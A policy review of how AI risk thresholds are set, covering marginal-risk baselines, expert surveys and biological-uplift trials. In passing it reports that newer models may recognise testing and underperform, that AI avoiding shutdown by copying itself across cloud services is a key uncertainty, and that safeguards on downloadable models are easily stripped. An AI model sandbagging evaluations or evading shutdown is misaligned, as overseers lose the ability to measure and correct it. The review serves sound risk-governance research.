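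A hypothetical lending model that wrongly rejected one applicant in 200 would turn away 50,000 people in 10 million applications. There would be no single incident to investigate, and most of those people would never learn that their rejection was a mistake. Chin distinguishes harms in which a model succeeds at something people don't want from harms in which it fails at something they do want. Capability thresholds can detect only the first kind. The lending model would not trigger one, because its harm comes from mistakes, and making it more capable might even make it safer.

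Raman and colleagues therefore recommend other kinds of limits alongside capability thresholds. Regulators could forbid AI in areas such as health care or lending when risk estimates are too uncertain. A threshold for misinformation could depend on how far it spreads and how many people engage with it. These limits depend on how people use the model, so a developer can't fully apply them before release.

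The unit used to measure harm also matters. A regulator that counts deaths may tolerate a system that a regulator measuring quality of life would reject. Infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one.

Developers can reply that their frameworks were never meant to cover everything. The Frontier Model Forum reserves special treatment for harms that are too sudden to stop or impossible to undo, and a lender can correct a biased model once someone notices the bias. Leaving other harms to be corrected later is reasonable if someone is checking for them, but the lending model's bias would show up only in statistics that the lender or a regulator had decided to collect.

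These limits still require an account of how the harm arises, though not necessarily one with an attacker. Raman and colleagues recommend starting with a limited number of risk scenarios, so in practice they want a longer list with more kinds of threshold attached. The pathways will be harder to draw. Chin notes that traditional risk methods suit harms that follow a straight chain of causes. For harms with feedback loops, he suggests methods such as systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks for ways that control over a system can break down. Murray and colleagues do not claim that SaferAI's method works for bias or labour market disruption.

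### Triggers that need no scenario

If some pathways to harm can't be foreseen, a regulator might prefer a trigger that doesn't depend on foreseeing them. The simplest is training compute. A rule covering every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute applies whether the danger turns out to be a virus, a cyberattack or something new. Thresholds based on the pace of AI progress have a similar appeal.

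A compute threshold is a poor guide to harm, and it is also hard to set and measure. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that policymakers seemed to have settled on 10²⁶ operations "rather arbitrarily". Raman and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to measure compute. They also warn that a dangerous model may not need a large training run, because people can increasingly afford to fine-tune an open model (train it further for their own purposes).

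European law lets regulators consider other signs when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. These include its number of parameters (the adjustable values set in training), its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its number of registered users, and its reach, for instance whether at least 10,000 business users will have access. A trigger based on reach could catch a mediocre but widely used model that a capability threshold would miss.

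These triggers are useful as filters, but they only start an inspection. A regulator that found a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would still have to decide what to test for, and would probably begin with the familiar list of biological weapons and cyberattacks. The trigger does ensure that someone examines the model even if its developer thinks no scenario applies.

Safety cases, which OpenAI has called an aspiration, go further because they put the burden of proof on the developer. An unanswered question about an unfamiliar danger counts against the developer. Raman and colleagues favour this approach and hope it will encourage developers to release models in phases and compete to best demonstrate safety.

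The developer still has to say what the system is safe from. Murray and colleagues give the example of a safety case containing the claim that "all key hazards have been identified and estimated". Evidence for that claim would have to come from risk scenarios. A developer could instead argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, but it would first have to specify the ability.

Containment is more likely to cover unlisted pathways. If a model can't reach the internet, it can't attack a hospital, a bank or a power station over a network, and nobody needs to list the possible targets. The developer then needs a threat model of the containment itself. That is a much smaller problem, but the break-in at Hugging Face showed that it is still a real one. Containment also helps little once the developer wants to sell the model to the public.

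Long safety arguments are also difficult because, as Murray and colleagues note, confidence in the conclusion requires very high confidence in each supporting claim. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, it can be only about 90% sure that all ten are true. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, it would need to be 99.9% sure of every claim. A general-purpose model needs more claims than a narrow one because the developer must account for many capabilities and their interactions.

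### Searching for the missing scenarios

Defenders of threat models can concede that their lists are incomplete and try to extend them methodically. Nuclear engineers do this with probabilistic risk assessment, which identifies hazards throughout a system and estimates how likely and how severe the consequences could be. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the method for AI. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the assessor starts from the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the actions its environment allows, then traces how each could lead to harm. This approach has some chance of finding a danger that nobody had in mind.

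To estimate how likely a scenario is, the assessor multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone would misuse it if it does, and that the misuse would cause harm. With invented values of 80%, 10% and 5%, the result is 0.4%. The assessor then places the result in a broad band that spans orders of magnitude, which for this scenario might be 0.1% to 1%. The scenario would stay in that band even if the true figure were twice as high, so the method can work with rougher estimates than SaferAI's can.

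Chin's scheme could also help with the search. He describes risks along seven dimensions:

- whether the harm is intended
- whether it comes from a model's success or failure
- whether humans, AI systems or both cause it
- whether it involves one agent or several
- whether its causes form a straight chain
- whether it spreads to people outside the activity
- whether it is a direct effect or a later consequence

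An analyst can derive a new scenario by changing one feature of a familiar one. For example, a biological attack is deliberate, but similar harm could arise unintentionally from an accident at a legitimate laboratory that relied on a model's advice.

Both methods produce more scenarios than anyone can study. Chin's dimensions can be combined in 192 ways, and Murray and colleagues call the range of scenarios from probabilistic risk assessment "potentially overwhelming". The assessor still chooses a few, as SaferAI does, but from a wider and less familiar set. Raman and colleagues also warn that anyone who relies on probabilistic risk assessment alone may concentrate on dangers that happen to have meaningful probabilities.

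Carpenter and colleagues are more concerned with events that nobody has imagined. They warn against the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's term for the tendency to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. They borrow their remedy from American terrorism insurance. The government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack in which a car bomb scatters radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, time of day and wind direction.

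Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI in repeated rounds. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates its probability and cost. The agency combines the estimates with evidence from real events, publishes a revised figure and writes another story. Each round is meant to identify some events that nobody had imagined before. Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that the writers and the underwriters should work independently. They also expect the procedure to reduce exaggerated fears, because a story with every step spelled out is easier to reject if one of the steps is implausible.

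The detail has drawbacks. A catastrophe at a particular place and time is much less likely than a catastrophe of that general kind, so someone must still judge how many similar stories each story represents, which is the problem SaferAI faces with its nine models. Vivid details can also make an unlikely story more convincing. The agency would also have to keep some of its stories secret, as with any detailed weapons scenario.

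### Leaving room for what nobody listed

No search can show that a list is complete, and Carpenter and colleagues think it is impossible to anticipate every pathway to extreme harm from advanced AI. But a developer can allow for unlisted pathways when it sets the threshold. With a limit of $50 million, it might reserve $20 million for them and require the listed pathways to total less than $30 million. The developer that had modelled only one pathway, at $30 million, would already have reached the limit for listed pathways.

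Raman and colleagues suggest a cruder margin for models with downloadable weights, which a developer can't recall after release. The developer might set the threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert, rather than at that level.

The size of any such margin is a judgement, but the searches provide some evidence. If each new round of scenarios adds several million dollars to the estimated harm, the list is probably far from complete and the margin should be larger. The developer has some reason to make it smaller if ten rounds by different teams add almost nothing, although all ten teams could have missed the same thing.

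## Why experts disagree about pathways and baselines

Experts who agree that something is a danger can still disagree about how likely it is, how it would happen and how much AI adds to it. Two studies show how far apart they are. One collected anonymous judgements from 272 experts, and the other had 22 people argue with each other for eight weeks.

### Agreement that the risks are serious

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters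 ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, based on how likely each level was within five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments added no new safeguards. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, both fell to about 12%, and no average fell below 5%.

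The experts disagreed more than these averages show. An average of 20% could mean that everyone said about 20%, or that a quarter of the panel said 80% and the rest said zero. Estimates of expected harm clustered around "substantial" (up to 99 deaths or $100 million in losses), but experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that act against human goals. When each expert chose up to three risks that worried them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

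The averages may also be too high. Some of the experts had volunteered, all of them rated their own specialities, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Readers also can't combine the 18 figures into one overall probability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation, because the catastrophes are probably linked and nobody asked the experts about them jointly.

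The more serious problem for setting thresholds is that experts who gave the same number may have been thinking of different events. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot, and a threshold designed for the second would not help an expert worried about the first. Comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals differed just as much. One expert expected models that could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours by 2030 and mount sustained attacks on infrastructure. Another said AI had no goals of its own and blamed the human values built into it. The study is good evidence that these experts consider AI dangerous, but weak evidence for any particular threat model.

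### Eight weeks of argument

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested whether experts would agree more if they had time to argue properly. It published the results in 2024. The participants were 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

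The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Some of the small change had causes outside the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

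Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants searched for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

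The groups differed more about the longer term. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The groups' median forecasts were much closer, at 40% and 30%, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes.

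The study's participants were chosen because they disagreed, and extinction by 2100 is much harder to study than most of the harms in safety frameworks. Ransomware specialists might well agree after a week with the same incident reports. The study also suggests that some disputes about probability matter less than they seem to. Several sceptics considered a 1% risk of existential catastrophe high, and one thought the policy response should be the same at 1% as at 25%. People with such views could agree that a model needs safeguards but would struggle to agree on whether its risk was below a numerical limit.

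### Where the disagreements come from

Some disagreements persist because there are few or no past events to learn from. Suppose one expert thinks a certain kind of attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, and another says 5%. The chance of seeing no attack in 20 years is 82% if the first expert is right and 36% if the second is, so 20 years without an attack would favour the first only slightly. More data would eventually settle the question, but the most informative data would come from actual attacks, so researchers have to rely on near misses and trials of individual steps.

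Experts can also agree on the overall risk but disagree about the bottleneck. In the hospital example, a ransomware attack might need two steps, moving through the network and destroying the backups. One expert thinks criminals succeed at the first step 5% of the time and at the second 90% of the time. Another expert thinks the reverse. Both conclude that 4.5% of attacks succeed. If an AI model then made movement through the network certain to succeed, the first expert's estimate would rise to 90%, but the second's would rise only to 5%. Investigations of failed attacks could show who is right, if both experts have access to them.

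Adaptation is harder to study, because a correct estimate can become wrong within a year. If AI lets criminals send twice as many deceptive emails but better filters halve the share that gets through, the number of victims stays the same. Two experts could accept the results of a trial of the emails and still disagree about whether the filters will improve in time. Past behaviour offers some guidance. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, judge what the Islamic State might do with AI partly from how jihadist groups have adopted other technologies. They also warn of rare, unexpected events, which that record can't rule out.

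Estimates may also differ because experts use different cut-offs for severe harm. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the Delphi panel's figures. But one major tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's cut-off was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues raised the study's financial cut-off from $10 billion after testing the survey, because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

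Data can show how likely an event is once people have agreed on a cut-off, but the choice of cut-off is partly a matter of values. The Delphi study had to put permanent authoritarian rule on the same level as a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such rule might belong closer to 100 million. No experiment could settle where it belongs, how much risk to accept for a given benefit, or who should bear the burden of proof when evidence is limited.

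Other disputes are about what terms mean. "Avoid being shut down" could mean that an AI system can copy itself across several commercial cloud services, or that it can break into secure computing centres, which is much harder. Two experts could therefore watch the same demonstration and disagree about whether the system had shown this capability. The Delphi survey's term "pragmatic mitigations" caused a similar problem, because its brief definition allowed each expert to imagine different policies. Better definitions would resolve such disputes without new evidence. It makes sense to settle definitions first, because people often can't tell whether they disagree about anything else until they agree on terms.

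### What can be predicted about AI-enabled terrorism

A 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center tried to anticipate how terrorists might use AI in a major attack. It covered attacks that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds close to those in California's law. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, described the findings in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*.

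The researchers think they can predict fairly well what kind of attack to expect and where the attackers would get the model. The attack would probably be biological, chemical or cyber, and the attackers would probably use either a closed model with poor safeguards or one with downloadable weights. Casper argues that a developer who controls all access to a model can make it very secure, though not perfectly, by combining training, filters and monitoring. Downloadable models are much harder to protect because a user can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars at most. Casper says about 15,000 models with their refusals removed are already available on Hugging Face.

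They are much less sure about timing. Casper considers the risk credible within months or a year or two, if not already, but can't point to a date. He is also less certain about biological and chemical attacks than about cyberattacks, because there is less open research on them and no major incident has occurred. He expected a downloadable model to match the cyber abilities of the closed models Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because downloadable models have stayed about six months behind closed ones.

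This is useful for setting thresholds, because a developer needs to know which capability to test for more than when an attack will happen. The distinction between closed and downloadable models also supports different thresholds for each. But the three kinds of attack are the ones companies and government institutes already watch for, so the prediction may partly reflect where people have been looking.

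Others are concerned about different threats. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorists will use widely available AI tools opportunistically, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

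Both views could be right, because terrorism as a whole could change gradually while the chance of a single very large attack rises. The casualty cut-off also affects which pathways matter. A bomb can injure more than 50 people, so conventional attacks belong in a threat model built on the Belfer Center's definition, but they would almost never reach the Delphi study's cut-off of a million deaths. Evidence on how terrorists use AI could settle part of the dispute, but whether to spend more on preventing frequent small attacks or rare large ones is partly a question of values.

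### Risk compared with what?

Two experts who agree on the pathway and on every probability in it can still disagree about whether a model is dangerous, because marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), describes several baselines in use. The invented figures below show how much the choice matters. In this example, people without training complete a dangerous task 12% of the time with a new model's help.

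| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | Difference with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people without AI | 2% | 10 points higher |
| Trained specialists without AI | 30% | 18 points lower |
| Untrained people with the developer's previous model | 10% | 2 points higher |
| Untrained people with a competitor's model | 11% | 1 point higher |

Depending on the baseline, a developer could truthfully say that the same model increases danger sixfold, increases it negligibly, or is less capable than a specialist. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

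Using a world without AI as the baseline gives the fullest account of what AI has added. SaferAI uses this baseline for cyberattacks, although it is becoming harder to observe. Murray and colleagues note that it hardly makes sense for loss of control, because that risk doesn't exist without AI.

Human performance is a familiar standard, but a human baseline depends on which people the testers choose and how hard those people try. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for more rigorous human baselines and fuller reporting of how researchers obtain them. Comparing a model with specialists can also mislead, because a model that brings thousands of amateurs halfway to a specialist's level may add a great deal of risk without outperforming the specialist.

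The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline to measure, since the company has both models and can run the same tests on them. Competitors' models are the most disputed baseline. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", but the October 2024 version of this provision applied more widely. Google DeepMind partly narrowed its own provisions in September 2025. It dropped a general statement that its safeguards might depend on what others did, but it can still relax security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

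### How a moving baseline hides growth

Suppose that a company accepts any new model that adds no more than 10% to the risk of the one before. Every release adds exactly 10%, so every release passes. If the first model's risk is 100, the risk after each later release is:

| Later releases | Risk | Increase over the last release | Increase over the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
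| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |

After eight releases, the risk has more than doubled, though no single test has shown an increase of more than 10%. A company that compared each model with the first and allowed an increase of up to 50% would have stopped at the fifth release.

Risk can grow faster when the baseline is competitors' models, because each company can build on the others' increases. If three companies each make eight releases, and each release is 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available, the risk rises almost tenfold. Raman and colleagues therefore warn of exponential growth, and they consider comparisons with earlier releases especially unsuitable for models with downloadable weights.

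European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones. Under a principle called GAMAB, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing one. Because this rule allows no increase in risk, regulators can apply it repeatedly without making transport more dangerous, whereas under a rule that allows a small increase each time, the increases could add up.

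### Is marginal risk a good measure?

One argument for using marginal risk, the risk a model adds, is that developers don't cause most of the harm in the world. Criminals were launching cyberattacks on hospitals long before chatbots existed, so a limit on the total harm from such attacks would rule out even a harmless model. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, but not for those it creates. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate, because trials can measure uplift, while total risk depends on rare catastrophes for which there is little evidence.

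Considering marginal risk also helps direct safeguards to where they will reduce risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have applied this reasoning to competitors' models. If an equally capable model is available without safeguards, restricting their own may barely reduce the total risk.

Critics reply that this reasoning frees everyone from responsibility. A post on the forum LessWrong, titled *marginal risk is bs*, calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. Its example is a biology laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The risk would be unacceptable even if other laboratories were equally careless.

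A commenter on the post argued that even with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk could be more than three to ten times smaller than the total. In the commenter's example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if one of them stopped. Each could claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, but if all three continued for that reason, a catastrophe would be almost certain.

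Comparisons with competitors also have practical problems. A company has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, when it may not be sure of its own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Even a correct comparison may not justify weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that some harms, such as dangerous health advice, grow with the number of users. If a rival's unsafe chatbot has one million users and a company with nine million users adopts the same standards, the number of people exposed rises from one million to ten million. And if several companies have promised to match the weakest safeguards, one company that lowers its safeguards could lead all the others to lower theirs at once.

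A baseline can also become outdated after a model's release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that users may fine-tune a downloaded model in ways that weaken its protections, so its risk can grow after the original comparison. The framework recommends deciding in advance which changes will require a new evaluation. It also finds that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools, so marginal-risk arguments often depend on comparisons that haven't been made.

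The critics are right about competitors, but their objection doesn't rule out using marginal risk. A baseline fixed at one date, such as the technology available in 2023, still separates the effect of AI from other causes and doesn't rise with each release. A developer could report the increase in risk over that baseline alongside the increase over today's models. The first figure would measure the accumulated risk, and the second how much the developer could reduce it by holding back its own model. If the first were high and the second low, the developer could do little on its own, and any effective limit would have to apply to its competitors too.

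## Biological weapons: novices, experts and the hardest step

Developers agree more about biological weapons than about any other threat model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the frameworks of six companies and found slight variations on one threshold. A model crosses it if, compared with the other resources available, it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological weapon. But experts still disagree about whether any model has crossed it, largely because they disagree about which step stops most would-be attackers.

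### Novices and experts

The novice threshold is based on a concern about how many people could attempt an attack. Suppose one person in ten million would carry out a biological attack if they could. A group of 50,000 trained specialists would almost certainly include no such person, but if a model gave the same ability to 50 million people, about five of them would use it to attack. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that specialists are as likely as anyone else to want to attack.

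Several companies have a separate threshold for models that help experts, because a skilled team with a good model might create a weapon worse than any that exists. The Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring how much models help low-skilled people, but Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also had thresholds for models that help experts create novel weapons.

A model could be dangerous without crossing either of OpenAI's thresholds. The novice threshold covers models that help beginners make known weapons, and the expert threshold mainly covers models that help experts make new ones. A model that helped only trained biologists, and only with known weapons, could fall below both. Microsoft's framework has a "medium" level for this case. The gap matters because people with some training can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so they may gain more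 from it than beginners do.

### The wording at three companies

The table compares OpenAI's wording from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help (novice threshold) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
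| How much help | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Significantly help" | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Expert threshold | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make a threat without human help | A well-funded team can use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop and deploy a new weapon | None |

In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated its framework to add Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches a critical level, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

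None of the three specifies how many people a model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, one would succeed under the first reading and all 10,000 under the second.

Anthropic's novice threshold used to include a baseline, as OpenAI's still does. Anthropic's 2024 policy compared full access to a model with the online resources available in 2023, and assumed the attacker had funding and up to a year. The threshold no longer includes that comparison, so "significantly" is harder to interpret.

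Anthropic's expert threshold has changed more. In April 2026, it covered significant help to threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, in making weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic acknowledged that month that "many models already" gave such help if the threshold was read literally, but said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

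The threshold now requires a model to substitute for expertise that only a few hundred people have. The team using it might have millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model's contribution is measured against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

The new threshold is easier to test because it specifies the team, the baseline and the harm. It covers somewhat less destructive weapons than the old one, but it requires much more than "significant help" from the model. Anthropic made the revision a month after acknowledging that its model met the old wording. The revision may well be an honest correction, but developers set thresholds in advance partly so that they can't redefine them once a model meets them.

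### Four candidates for the hardest step

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and identifies the main barrier at each. Information is the main barrier only at the planning stage. Later stages depend more on practical skill, physical materials and getting past institutions that watch for attacks.

If knowledge is the bottleneck, written questions are a reasonable test. The novice threshold is then low, and leading models have probably crossed it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. Virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence.

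Others think the main obstacle is hands-on skill. Much laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. If so, a model could answer every written question correctly and still be little use to a beginner, so the right test would be a laboratory trial. Brent and McKelvey, whose 2025 work the harmonisation paper discusses, doubt that tacit knowledge is such a strong barrier and report that current models can already guide users through some demanding work.

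An attacker also needs materials and equipment. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information alone may not be enough for someone without a laboratory or dangerous materials. If materials are the main obstacle, a model becomes dangerous when it can help people get past controls on those materials or make some of the physical work unnecessary. Better screening by suppliers would then reduce the danger even if the model did not change.

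Finally, perhaps very few people want to carry out such an attack. Successful sophisticated biological attacks have been almost nonexistent in modern times, but this could be either because few people want to attack or because many do and lack the ability. The historical record therefore can't show how much a more helpful model would matter. Tests of a model's biology knowledge don't measure intent, so intelligence about violent groups and monitoring of users would be more informative.

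| Suspected bottleneck | What the model would have to do | Suitable test | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Answer specialist questions reliably | Written questions, with experts for comparison | Low, and probably already crossed |
| Hands-on skill | Coach a beginner through practical work | Laboratory trial with and without the model | Higher, and dependent on who uses the model |
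| Materials | Help users get past controls, or replace physical work | Controlled tests of AI agents and laboratory automation | Changes with suppliers' controls |
| Intent | Make more people willing to try | Intelligence and monitoring of users | Capability alone is a poor guide |

An attacker has to overcome all four barriers, so a model that removes the knowledge barrier may barely raise the chance of success if another remains. The harmonisation paper cautions against relying on this, because some stages have several alternative routes and an attacker needs only one of them to work.

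The barriers are also weakening. Chatbots mostly supply information, but specialised biological design tools, such as models that predict protein structure, can help design the agent itself. Other systems connect AI to smart glasses and robots to help with laboratory work in real time. As automation improves, work that used to require practical training may require only good instructions, which AI can supply. None of the systems the paper reviews has produced a weapon from start to finish, but they suggest that developers should regularly check whether a lack of skill and materials still holds attackers back.

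### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had to find the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

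The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so there was no evidence that AI helped people finish. However, the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest for growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), where it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

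Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, and put the probability that AI helped at about 85%. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success about a quarter less likely, to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

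The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences or materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

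These results support the view that hands-on skill was a barrier for novices in mid-2025, but five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks using only the internet. If OpenAI's threshold means enabling a tiny fraction of novices, this trial is too small to detect the difference a model makes.

### What the trial can show about later models

The trial is weak evidence that even the models of mid-2025 were harmless, because it could easily have missed a moderate effect. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

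The trial is weaker evidence about newer models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, scores rose from about 41% for GPT-5, released during the trial, to about 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A more accurate model might help beginners considerably if they failed because models gave them wrong answers, but hardly at all if they failed because they lacked manual skill. Repeating the trial with newer models could separate these explanations, but no comparable laboratory study of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

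Users will also change, and people more familiar with AI might get more from the same models. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what models could do when connected to laboratory tools.

The trial differed from a real attack in ways that could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project, all of which made the trial easier than a real attack. But real attackers might have more than eight weeks and could recruit someone with training. The average result for a group of students is also a poor guide to what the most capable and determined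 person in a much larger population could do.

### What experts predicted

A companion study asked specialists and superforecasters to predict the results in advance. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, overestimating both how many novices would finish and how much AI would help. But growing cells, which was thought to be hard to learn without a teacher, was easier than expected.

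Estimates of biological risk depend heavily on expert judgement, so this is a useful check. Experts who overestimate what novices can do in a laboratory could set the threshold too low. One trial can't establish that they make the same mistake about real attacks, which also depend on materials, intent and the response of governments.

### Why other studies find more uplift

Computer-based tasks give a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

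The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the best available answers. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The two studies are compatible because AI can greatly improve a beginner's answers to biological questions without making the beginner much better at laboratory work. A developer using only Zhang's kind of test might conclude that its model had crossed the novice threshold, while one using only a laboratory trial might conclude that it had not. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that software built around a model can increase the model's abilities and let users get help that its own restrictions would block, so testers should examine the complete system that people will use.

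Studies of attack planning have also had mixed results. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, asked teams to plan biological attacks with or without AI. They found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, but the models they tested are now old. Anthropic has since run its own uplift trials, in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Both results were below the warning level of 2 that the company had registered in advance.

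The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more serious errors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that Anthropic used small samples and gave no uncertainty ranges, so the rise and the fall could both be noise. Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested and perform worse than they could. A result of 1.97 therefore does not reliably show that the true figure is below 2.

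### Treating a threshold as crossed

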